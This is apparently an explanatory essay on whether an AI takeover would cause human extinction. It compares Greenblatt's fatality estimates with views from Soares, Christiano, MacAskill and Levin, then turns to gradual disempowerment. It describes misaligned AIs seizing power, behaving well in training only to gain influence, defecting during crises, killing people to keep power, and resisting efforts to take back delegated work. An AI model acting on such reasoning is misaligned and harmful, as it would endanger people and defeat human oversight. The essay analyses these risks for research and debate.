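If sparing humanity takes so few resources, a very small motive could be enough. Suppose it takes one billionth of an AI's resources, and the AI is willing to give up one ten-millionth. The AI would then be willing to give up a hundred times what is needed, even though human survival would be a trivial part of its aims. If many AIs shared power, only a few of them might need to care. MacAskill's list of possible motives includes concern for humans, nostalgia, and a scientific interest in experimenting on people.

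One way AI systems might come to care about people is through training, since they learn from human writing and developers reward them for being considerate. Christiano expects their preferences to be messy, and he knows of no plausible theory of AI psychology that would make us confident they would not care about people at all. A commenter asked whether today's language models, which seem to care about people, counted against the argument. Soares said the models showed some understanding of human values, but he did not think that predicting what a caring person would say was much evidence of caring.

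In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds work. A mind that differed in those details would probably end up with something far from what we would call niceness. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both sides are extrapolating from humans and from much weaker AI systems.

A second source is promises. MacAskill suggests that an AI might make them to some humans to get their help. For example, it might need technicians to keep its data centres running until it had enough robots. Afterwards it would have no use for the technicians, so the promise would protect them only if the AI valued keeping its word or if breaking it would make other AIs stop trusting it. Keeping a promise to even a few thousand people could prevent extinction, though it wouldn't protect anyone else.

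The AI might also spare people because someone else wanted it to. It might one day meet aliens who would trade something for living humans. Some researchers think that a kind of trade, which they call acausal trade, is possible even without contact. For example, humans who have kept control of AI in some distant part of the universe might use some of their resources for whatever our AI wants, provided that it spares us. If our AI correctly predicted this, it could spare us in return.

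Christiano describes a related possibility in which people simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI could not easily rule out being in such a simulation, and sparing people would be an easy precaution. Christiano thinks such reasons are quite strong when the AI would give up so little.

Soares says that one theory of cooperation between distant agents has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely, but he finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. In that case, there might be no living humans until a buyer revived someone. People who disagree about whether this counts as survival could give different probabilities of extinction while expecting the same events.

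### Whether slight caring would keep people alive

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an AI could care a little about humans without wanting to keep actual people alive. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, compares this with people's care for nature. Even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or the parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that liked humans might similarly change them to suit its other preferences. In the discussion under his post, Soares said he would not count it as survival if an AI replaced us with an "optimized" imitation.

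They then imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or fulfil their spiteful desires as readily as their kind ones. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many ways an AI could care about humans badly, and do not predict any of them.

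This is a better argument for a bad future than for extinction. People are still alive in at least four of their seven examples. If an AI forced humanity to live by the values of the 2020s, humans would be permanently disempowered but not extinct.

Christiano also doubts that a slightly kind AI would help people in ways they found as bad as murder. He argues that if someone tries to help a creature and it clearly hates the help, they would normally try something else. During their debate, Soares said he had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them.

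Caring slightly might also make no difference to what the AI does. Someone who likes tea almost as much as coffee may still order coffee every time, and an AI might like having humans around but like an extra galaxy of computers more. If it could reach four billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be four galaxies, which is a lot to give up for a weak preference. Greenblatt replies that he means a motive strong enough for the AI to give up the resources required, however large they are in absolute terms. He thinks people have motives like this, since most would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

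### Impatient, competing and threatened AIs

An AI would give up little by sparing humanity only if it were patient and had no serious rivals. Suppose an AI values resources half as much if they arrive a year later. By waiting one month, it would lose about 5.6% of the value of everything it expected to gain, more than 50 million times a billionth. Such an AI might care about people quite a lot and still refuse to accept a delay to spare them. Christiano lists impatience among the reasons why an AI might kill humanity.

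Competition between AIs could have the same effect. Suppose two AIs are at war, and the industry of each doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of its rival's, and it may lose everything. A few days' head start would not give AIs as a group more in the long run, but it could give one of them a much larger share. When he wrote his comment, Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

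Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If so, the AI would have less need to hurry, so haste would be a weaker reason for it to kill people. Soares would then have to rely more on the AI's indifference to people.

An AI might also kill people to win or keep power. Christiano thinks a fairly weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, or might struggle to be sure that living humans were harmless. MacAskill replies that a superintelligence would not need to kill everybody to get power, and that doing so would be wasteful. Both may be right, because they are talking about AIs of different strengths.

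The more an AI has to fear from people, the less able it is to kill them all. An AI at war with people has a reason to kill enough of them to win, which could be billions, but not necessarily the last few survivors on a remote island. To cause extinction, it would have to either use a weapon that left no survivors or go on to destroy any survivors' habitat with its industry.

### What each side has to defend

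Yudkowsky and Soares have to defend the strong version of the first premise, that no AI with enough power to protect people would care about them enough to make a tiny sacrifice for them. Soares believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. But in his post he only refers readers to the arguments for this. If some AIs would care slightly, Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue from the third premise that humans would remain too dangerous to leave alive, or from the second that even a short delay would be too great a loss for the AI.

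Their critics can accept that AI would want more resources and would be able to kill everyone, but they have to reject the strong version of the first premise. They also have to show that an AI would have a motive that would protect living people, last as the AI changed itself, and outweigh any motive to harm them. A very small preference could just as easily work against us. Christiano points out that an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might not like humans very much.

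Soares and Christiano would both work to prevent an AI takeover even if they were sure that some humans would survive it. Soares cares far more about whether humanity gets to shape the future of the universe than about whether an AI leaves people a spare asteroid. Christiano thinks the chance that a takeover would kill billions is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he cares about what kind of civilisation people build as well as whether they survive.

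## Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after an AI takeover

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance that humans die out after an AI takeover at only about 25%. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, posted in September 2025, he builds this figure from guesses about narrower questions, so readers who disagree can see which guess they would change.

Greenblatt also estimates that a takeover would kill about 50% of the people alive today "in expectation". This is an average over all the ways a takeover could go, weighted by likelihood, so it does not mean that half of humanity would die in a typical takeover. The expected share of deaths would also be 50% if a takeover were equally likely to kill everyone or no one.

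Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. When LessWrong featured the post, he said it was a pity there was nothing better on the topic to feature. He began writing it because someone else's estimates of deaths and extinction seemed much too low to him, but he also finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die. The same text is on the website of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, as *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, with the subtitle "Large fractions of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely".

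### What Greenblatt counts as takeover, death and extinction

Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The AIs must be acting flagrantly against their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans can be controlling them. This excludes a dictator who rules the world with obedient AI, as well as AIs that bought their power from humans and mostly kept their side of the deal. The 25% therefore does not apply to milder losses of control, such as an AI system that spreads like a computer virus.

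Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI turns them into very different people without their informed consent, even if their bodies are still alive. For example, he would count everyone as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of the AI. An AI might also scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, known as uploads. Greenblatt counts uploads as alive, even though they no longer have bodies, if they agreed to the process or would accept it after thinking it over.

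One reader objected that most people, given their current beliefs, would see this second kind of upload as closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt replied that his numbers would not change much if he counted every upload without informed consent as a death. An AI that cared about people's wishes could keep them physically alive with few extra resources.

Extinction means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover, and because of it. Greenblatt would not count people freely choosing to die out. The window is long enough to include slow extinctions, such as one where an AI prevents all births but otherwise leaves everyone alone, and the last person dies of old age a century later.

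### How the numbers add up

Greenblatt considers three ways people could die: the AIs' industrial expansion, a specific wish to kill or change people, and the takeover itself.

He thinks that AIs with effectively all power would kill everyone if they had no reason to keep humans alive, probably as a by-product of expanding their industry. He puts the chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, such as concern for them or a reward from someone else, at 85%. But he thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or competing with one another. They might also never get round to it, since human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have little to do with the rest of their work. The chance that the AIs have a small motive and that it is enough is therefore

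0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%.

Greenblatt then gives a 30% chance that the AIs have a much larger motive, which would usually overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. This raises the result to about 72%, and he raises it slightly further because some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

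Greenblatt does not derive the 15%. It happens to equal the chance that the AIs have no motive to keep people alive (100% − 85%), the case in which he expects everyone to die.

| How people could die | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs specifically want to kill or change people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

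The second row covers AIs that pick up odd preferences about humans because humans feature heavily in their training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the people alive today. Someone might also pay an AI to harm people or to threaten to do so.

The third row covers AIs that kill people to gain or keep power. Greenblatt thinks they could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. Failed attempts could kill many people before any AI succeeded. But an AI might gain or keep power more easily by killing fewer people, for instance if it needed human allies for a while.

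The last column adds up to 24% (15% + 4% + 5%), which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. His 5% applies only in the 85% of cases where industrial expansion does not cause extinction, so it should add 4.25 percentage points. That makes the total about 23%, a trivial difference for numbers this rough.

In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

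0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about 50%.

Greenblatt does not show how he got the 35%, but his other figures give roughly the same number. They imply that in cases without extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover itself kills about 21%. If the two are independent, about 66% of people survive both (0.84 × 0.79) and 34% die. AIs that want to kill or change people add a little more to the total.

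### Which guesses matter most

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The claim that sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources comes closest to a physical estimate, but even that depends on how fast future industry could grow. One reader of the post doubted that anyone knew enough to give a numerical estimate.

It is still possible to see which inputs drive the answer. If the three causes of extinction are independent, with probabilities a, b and c, the chance that at least one of them happens is

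1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

With Greenblatt's inputs, this gives 22%, slightly less than his own total because it doesn't double-count overlapping cases. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AIs specifically want to kill or change people: 8% instead of 4% | 26% |
| Industrial expansion: 25% instead of 15% | 32% |
| The takeover itself: 25% instead of 5% | 39% |
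| Industrial expansion: 65% instead of 15% | 68% |
| Industrial expansion: 85% instead of 15% | 86% |

Greenblatt himself later moved towards the third row. In a comment, he raised his estimates for industrial expansion to about 35% for the death of more than half of humanity and about 25% for something effectively like extinction. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

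The 65% excludes any outside reward for sparing people. In the same comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about humans for their own sake to spare them. He gave about a 75% chance that trade with aliens or distant civilisations would provide enough reason, provided that the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent, the chance that AIs had at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. Someone who accepts the 35% but thinks the trade is fanciful would put the chance that AIs have no motive to spare people at 65%. If everyone dies in those cases, the chance of extinction is 68%.

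Greenblatt's low figure relies heavily on trade with beings that nobody has observed. He also agrees that the two motives, kindness and trade, are correlated. If he learned that humans, on reflection, would not care about rescuing other humans, he would expect AIs to be less kind and these other beings to offer fewer trades.

The last row comes from a reader of the Redwood Research version, who put the chance that AIs would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%, including all the forms of trade. This reader argued that if an AI cared about humans for their own sake, alignment would have gone so well that there would probably be no takeover. Greenblatt and this reader mostly agree about what would happen to people if AIs had no motive to spare them, but their disagreement about how likely that motive is moves the total from about a fifth to over four fifths.

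Other readers objected to the 5% for the takeover itself. One argued that once enough robots existed to keep things running, an AI only slightly smarter than humanity could greatly simplify the rest of its plan by releasing a deadly virus. Another thought starting a nuclear war might be the fastest route to power.

Greenblatt replied that coups among humans kill surprisingly few people, and guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The comparison with coups is weak because, as several readers pointed out, people who seize a country usually want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, and an AI may need neither. Greenblatt argued more convincingly that an AI that is steadily gaining power has little to gain from a massacre that would provoke a stronger response, and that once it is strong enough to withstand one, it may no longer need to kill anybody.

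### Levin's two peaks

In 2026 John Clark Levin published a reply to Greenblatt in which he predicted that either relatively few people would die or nearly everyone would. He gave these probabilities:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Humans die out, or AI keeps a tiny fraction of them in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

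Levin's main reason is that humans would fight back. For industrial expansion to kill billions of people and leave the rest alive, he argues, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about humans just enough to choose a bloodless route to power, but not enough to avoid killing billions as a side effect. He thinks people would more likely see that the oceans were about to boil and resist desperately, either defeating the AI in time or giving it a reason to exterminate them.

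He adds that societies tend to hold out for a while and then collapse suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. Air accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few crashes happen at the speed and angle that would kill half the passengers.

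The comparison with air accidents suits unintended deaths better than deliberate ones, because a superintelligence might well choose how many people to keep alive, while a pilot cannot choose how many passengers survive a crash. If the AI already has effectively all power, as Greenblatt's definition requires, resistance no longer threatens it. Levin's argument therefore applies mainly to the takeover itself, in which Greenblatt expects 25% of people to die on average, but allows that the figure could be anywhere from almost nobody to a majority.

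Greenblatt's averages are also compatible with a distribution that has two peaks. Suppose that after a takeover there is a 25% chance of extinction, a 25% chance that 99% of people die, and a 50% chance that nobody dies. The expected share of deaths is about 50%, although none of these outcomes is close to that. Linch, commenting on Hutchinson's post, made a similar point to Levin's. Linch found a death rate of around 35% implausible and thought that under 5% or over 95% was more likely, even in a very violent takeover. But Greenblatt's 35% is an average of good and bad cases, so it doesn't imply that he expects a death rate near 35%.

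If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average, while Greenblatt expects 50%. The figures in the table are not conditional on a takeover, so they include futures in which AI stays under control. Comparing Levin's 29% directly with Greenblatt's 25% would therefore make it look as if they almost agreed.

Levin does not give a separate probability of takeover, but his numbers suggest one. The cases in which more than 1% of people die add up to 37%. If these are exactly the takeovers, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the expected share of deaths after a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%, which is Levin's figure. If he reasoned this way, his peak of few deaths consists entirely of futures without a takeover, and the chance of near-total death given a takeover is 29 ÷ 37, or about 78%. That 78% is not a probability of extinction in Greenblatt's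 sense, because it includes the zoo scenario.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

Two years before Greenblatt's notes, Paul Christiano published probabilities to clear up confusion about his views. In them, he uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
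| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% extinction for other reasons, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano's estimates imply a 50% chance (11 ÷ 22) that most humans die, given a takeover. Greenblatt's figure is also 50%, but it is the average share of people he expects to die, not the chance that more than half do. Christiano has said he thinks the two quantities are fairly close.

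Christiano gives no separate figure for extinction after a takeover. A catastrophe with three billion survivors would count as most humans dying, so the chance that a takeover kills everyone within the ten years must be below 50%. One reader pointed out that another 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people after the ten years would raise the probability of most people dying, given a takeover, to 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. Christiano thinks almost all the takeover risk falls within the ten years, but deaths could come later than the takeover.

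By his numbers, if there is no takeover, the chance that most humans die is 9 ÷ 78, or about 11.5%. Ruling out a takeover, with nothing else changed, would lower the overall chance from 20% to 11.5%, so more than half of it would remain. Of the 46% chance of a ruined future, 26 percentage points are cases in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, but humanity has permanently lost the chance of a good future.

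Christiano warns that these are best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Dividing one such guess by another does not make either more precise, but it is still useful for checking what someone believes. Christiano gives 22% for takeover and 20% for most humans dying, but nearly half of the 20% comes from causes other than takeover, so the two figures don't imply that he thinks a takeover would almost always kill most people.

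### From a conditional probability to a forecast

In 2026 someone asked Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt, how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. Shlegeris put an AI takeover in that period at about 35%, and said that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes about what would follow. It is tempting to answer the original question by multiplying:

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%.

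The 9% is the chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so it includes extinctions long after the ten years are over. Greenblatt has explained that he imagined most deaths happening within a few years of a takeover, but that full extinction might take considerably longer. The 9% also leaves out extinction without a takeover, for instance through misuse. It could therefore be higher or lower than Shlegeris's forecast of extinction within ten years, which he did not give.

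The same multiplication works better for deaths because most of them would come soon after the takeover, so the 300-year window matters much less. Using Greenblatt's expected share, someone with these views should think that a person alive today has roughly an 18% chance (0.35 × 0.50) of dying because of a takeover that happens in the next ten years.

Other forecasts use different conditions and dates. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, MacAskill put the chance that humans survive past 2100, given that AI disempowers them, at over 50% and maybe 80% or more. This implies a chance of extinction by 2100 of less than 50%, and perhaps 20% or less. Although that is close to Greenblatt's 25%, the two estimates differ in scope. Human disempowerment is a broader condition than takeover, and MacAskill's estimate leaves out extinction after 2100, while Greenblatt's covers the 300 years after a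 takeover.

Greenblatt thinks that disagreements about the chance of extinction after a takeover should rarely change what people do, even if one person puts it at 10% and another at 90%. Survivors would still be disempowered, and he expects the long-run future to be much worse either way. His own figures partly support this view. If an average of 35% of people die when humanity survives, a 10% chance of extinction means that about 42% of people die in expectation, and a 90% chance means about 94%. Making extinction nine times as likely therefore only slightly more than doubles the expected number of deaths.

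The difference matters more for work that would save lives without preventing an eventual takeover. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts, which might include pandemics. If extinction after a takeover is only 10% likely, many of the people saved could live out their lives under AI rule, but if it is 90% likely, most of them would probably die within a few years.

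## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a takeover

Greenblatt's estimate starts after misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. But people could also lose control of their future without any AI seizing it or plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions, such as a company replacing its accountants with AI because its competitors already have. If they are right, humanity could permanently lose control and still be alive, so the scenario is a good test of the claim that loss of control is only a stage on the way to extinction.

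### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and governments work fairly well for people today, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also because the systems need their work. A government that let its citizens starve would soon run out of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

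AI that could do people's work would remove most of the influence they have because their labour is needed, and weaken the influence they have through spending and voting. People without wages have less to spend, and politicians can more safely ignore voters who have no labour to withdraw. In its introduction to an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours pointed out that liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution, probably not by coincidence. If governments began to share power because they needed educated and cooperative workers, they might stop sharing it when they no longer need them.

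Culture depends on people in a different way, because a belief system that makes its followers stop working or having children tends to die out with them. If AI did the work, a society could adopt such beliefs and still have a growing economy and a strong army, so competition between societies would no longer eliminate those beliefs.

AI could also make existing problems worse. Some companies make money by keeping people on their phones when they would rather be asleep, and AI would help them do it more effectively.

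### How an economy could stop feeding people

A wheat farm pays workers, who spend part of their wages on bread, so growing wheat is profitable. When AI-controlled machines can do the work for less, the farm's owner has to buy them or lose business to farms that do. Her former workers now have less to spend on bread.

Next, she lets an AI system decide what to plant and whom to sell to. It makes better decisions than she does, and she loses deals when buyers have to wait for her approval. Other owners do the same, and more and more of the farm's customers are automated companies buying from other automated companies. One year the best offer for the land comes from a company that wants to cover it with solar panels to power a data centre. The AI system accepts, as the owner would have wanted. The land stops producing food, even though everyone has acted sensibly and every machine has worked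 as intended.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people lose influence compared with AI but may still be getting richer. In the absolute kind, they can no longer get what they need.

A shrinking share of spending can turn into an absolute loss without anyone noticing much. Suppose people do 90% of all spending and automated companies do 10%. People's spending grows by 3% a year and the companies' by 30%. After 20 years, people spend about 80% more than before, but their share of all spending has fallen to 8%. They can buy more of anything factories can make more of, but the supply of land is fixed. If people and companies spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, people's share of it also falls from 90% to 8%.

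### How the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

A government could try to correct this by taxing the automated companies and giving everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed them. If most tax revenue came from a few companies, officials would also have a strong reason to serve those companies' interests.

Officials might not make many of the decisions themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Officials might come to see human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

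Voters could object, but by then AI systems might be producing most of what they read and watch. If people grew up with stories in which AI makes the important decisions well, they might see no reason to object. A government that restricted AI could also end up with a slower economy and a weaker army than its rivals. Culture, the economy and the state might each have corrected the other two, but all three would be changing at the same time.

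### Whether the process ends in extinction

Kulveit and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". This would happen through absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run organisations outbid people for land and energy, and the supply chains people depend on fail because maintaining them is no longer profitable. Humans would die out much as a wild species does when it loses its habitat, without anyone having decided to kill them.

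The argument does not depend on this claim about what might happen, because Kulveit and colleagues already count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. The 50% chance of extinction they mention is Andrew Critch's estimate, which they cite as related work.

Extinction needs much more explanation than disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on LessWrong by a critic of the paper, points out that people could demand that AI systems keep them alive, and that reasonably well-aligned systems would do it. In the critic's attempt at the most convincing version of the scenario, powerful people let themselves lose influence partly because they aren't going to die and so have no strong selfish reason to prevent it. For everyone to die, most people would have to ignore a threat to their own lives. The critic suggests that after many decades of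 cultural change they might believe that AI deserved to replace them, or take any warning as a personal attack.

The mildness that makes gradual disempowerment plausible also makes extinction a less likely outcome. If people began to starve, they would have every reason to resist, and they would fail only if they had already lost the power to change their situation.

### Christiano's earlier version

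Paul Christiano described a similar process in the first part of his post *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, AI is better at pursuing goals people can measure than the goals they actually have. It is easier to reduce the number of crimes people report than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. As AI gets better at hitting such targets, the targets diverge from what people wanted. Police forces suppress complaints, and advisers manipulate investors who try to improve the world into thinking they have succeeded.

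At first people notice these problems and fix them. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for humans to work out, so people hand that job to AI as well, again with a measurable target. People get richer for a while, countries that slow down fall behind, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die. In this scenario, our descendants eventually spread through the stars, but human values are only one of many influences on the world, and not a particularly strong one.

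The second part is more violent. Some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well in training because that helps them gain it. They remain useful until society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, they stop cooperating. Christiano expects a lot of destruction but does not say that everyone dies. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order that has no effect.

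Christiano blames both outcomes on a failure to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend. But Jan Kulveit wrote, in a reply to the LessWrong critic, that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved of, and handled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano also explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. He compared it to delegating work to 100 billion employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees, who would not want to lose their role, could easily stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

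### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that most writers imagine an existential catastrophe as a sudden event, which she calls the decisive hypothesis. The alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions gradually make society more fragile until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. For example, years of AI-generated disinformation and intrusive surveillance might destroy people's trust in their government, and the country might then collapse after a cyberattack it could once have survived.

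The distinction is about how a catastrophe comes about, and either kind can end in extinction. But it changes the significance of small harms, because under the accumulative hypothesis they can be among the causes of a catastrophe, while Apollo's scale only ranks them as less severe than one.

The second part of *What failure looks like* largely fits the accumulative hypothesis, since dependence on AI builds up slowly until a shock turns it into a breakdown. Gradual disempowerment fits neither hypothesis well. It is slow but needs no trigger or collapse, and the economy might boom throughout. It also fits poorly with Toby Ord's description of a catastrophe, quoted by Kasirzadeh, as "a single decisive event". If people lost their influence over fifty years, humanity's potential could be gone without anyone being able to say when that happened.

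### Comfort without influence

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates three things that people could lose in a takeover. These categories apply equally well to gradual disempowerment. The last column of the table applies them to a world in which AI runs everything and people live comfortably.

| Form of disempowerment | What it means | In a comfortable world that AI runs |
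|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI has illegitimate power over what people do | Perhaps, even if AI never uses the power |
| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves | No |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops | Yes |

Power over someone is not always domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' agreement and to their benefit. Bales also points out that AI would have little reason to control people if it had nothing to gain from their labour and nothing to fear from their anger. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human labour is worth almost nothing.

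Bales mostly considers AI systems with enormous ambitions. He notes that many systems with modest goals could together deprive people of resources, as locusts can strip a field although each eats little, but he leaves this possibility aside. The possibility he leaves aside is close to gradual disempowerment.

Loss of control is not always a stage before extinction. In the comfortable world, people have lost control permanently, and nothing further has to happen to them. The loss may still make extinction more likely. Bales says that people who want humanity to survive currently make many of the world's decisions, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. If a new disease appeared, for example, people would have to hope that the systems running the laboratories still had a reason to develop a vaccine.

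Estimates of what follows a takeover therefore can't be applied to loss of control in general. Suppose half of all permanent losses of control were takeovers, with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, and half were gradual, with a 5% chance. The overall chance of extinction after a permanent loss of control would then be 15%.

*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that people are more likely to lose control comfortably than to be killed. It compares this outcome to the way humans turned wolves into dogs, and AI to urban motorways, which destroyed neighbourhoods but are now hard to remove because so many people depend on them. It says AI would spare people because it needs them to pay its server bills and repair its cables, and because they would fight back if it tried to kill them. The first reason is weak in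 the long run, since it would no longer hold once robots could repair cables. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people should start to worry at exactly the point when AI no longer needs them.

### Whether permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction

For people alive now, extinction would be far worse than disempowerment, because most would much rather live comfortably without influence than die. The disagreement is about the long-run future and whether human influence has value in itself.

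Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of human control as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe supports this view, because a humanity that can never again affect its own future has lost most of its potential. Soares, too, cares most about who gets to shape the future.

The LessWrong critic replies that this assumes handing decisions to AI is bad. The critic argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI sharing their aims might achieve those aims better than they could. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake. If control means being able to set goals and achieve them, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* proposes, people who handed decisions to such AI might even gain some control.

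Kulveit responds by asking whose aims the AI would share. If government AI systems were loyal to the state as an institution, human officials would end up approving whatever the systems recommended, and if the systems were loyal to the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. "Human values shape the future" could describe either case, and many people would object to both. Christiano also expected thoughtful people living through his own scenario to disagree about whether it was bad, since the AI systems' purposes might not be obviously worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

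It might also matter whether people chose the arrangement, the way the basketball team accepted its coach. One commenter on the critic's notes hoped that if AI writers had to compete for human readers, they would persuade people to give up power only if giving it up was right. But people's consent means less if the systems that stand to benefit have shaped their opinions. And while a player can leave the team, people can't back out of a permanent arrangement, and their descendants never agreed to it.

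Bales raises a harder case, in which humans keep Earth and AI systems fill the rest of the Milky Way with their own civilisation. He leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. The answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is a good one, and partly on whether we are morally required to use as many resources as possible for good ends. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if value grows in proportion to resources and the AI civilisation is worthless, keeping only Earth is nearly as bad as extinction. If one flourishing planet is enough, humanity has lost very little.

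Bales adds that the answer may depend on whether we ask before or after AI systems are created. Once they existed, they might have moral status and greatly outnumber us. It could then be fair for them to have most of the say, but that would not make it a good idea to create them.

Another reason to rank extinction as worse is that it is certain to be permanent, whereas people who seem to have lost their influence forever may one day get it back. How much weight this deserves depends on whether Christiano is right that the systems could always stop them.

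### Whether owners and officials would keep control

The critic doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen to everyone, because people who lose their jobs to AI wouldn't automatically lose their property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the systems' running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners could also have AI invest their money, as venture capitalists do for clients today.

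Kulveit replies that it is hard to own a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. A later commenter added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good financial advice. Property rights and taxes also exist only as long as a state enforces them, so people's incomes would depend more on the state just when it had stopped needing them.

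Kulveit also argues that money can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but he no longer has either power.

Another commenter thought this example supported the opposite view, because English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne, which gave later monarchs good reason to give way peacefully. The nearest equivalent would be an ordinary takeover, in which AI violently took over a few countries and the rest surrendered.

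The critic finds it even harder to see how the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If AI were aligned, they could ask it where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, whose nominal heads often serve the institution more than they direct it. He expects AI systems to be loyal to the institution too. The critic asks why leaders would allow that, and why systems loyal to a state would ignore its official purpose of protecting its people.

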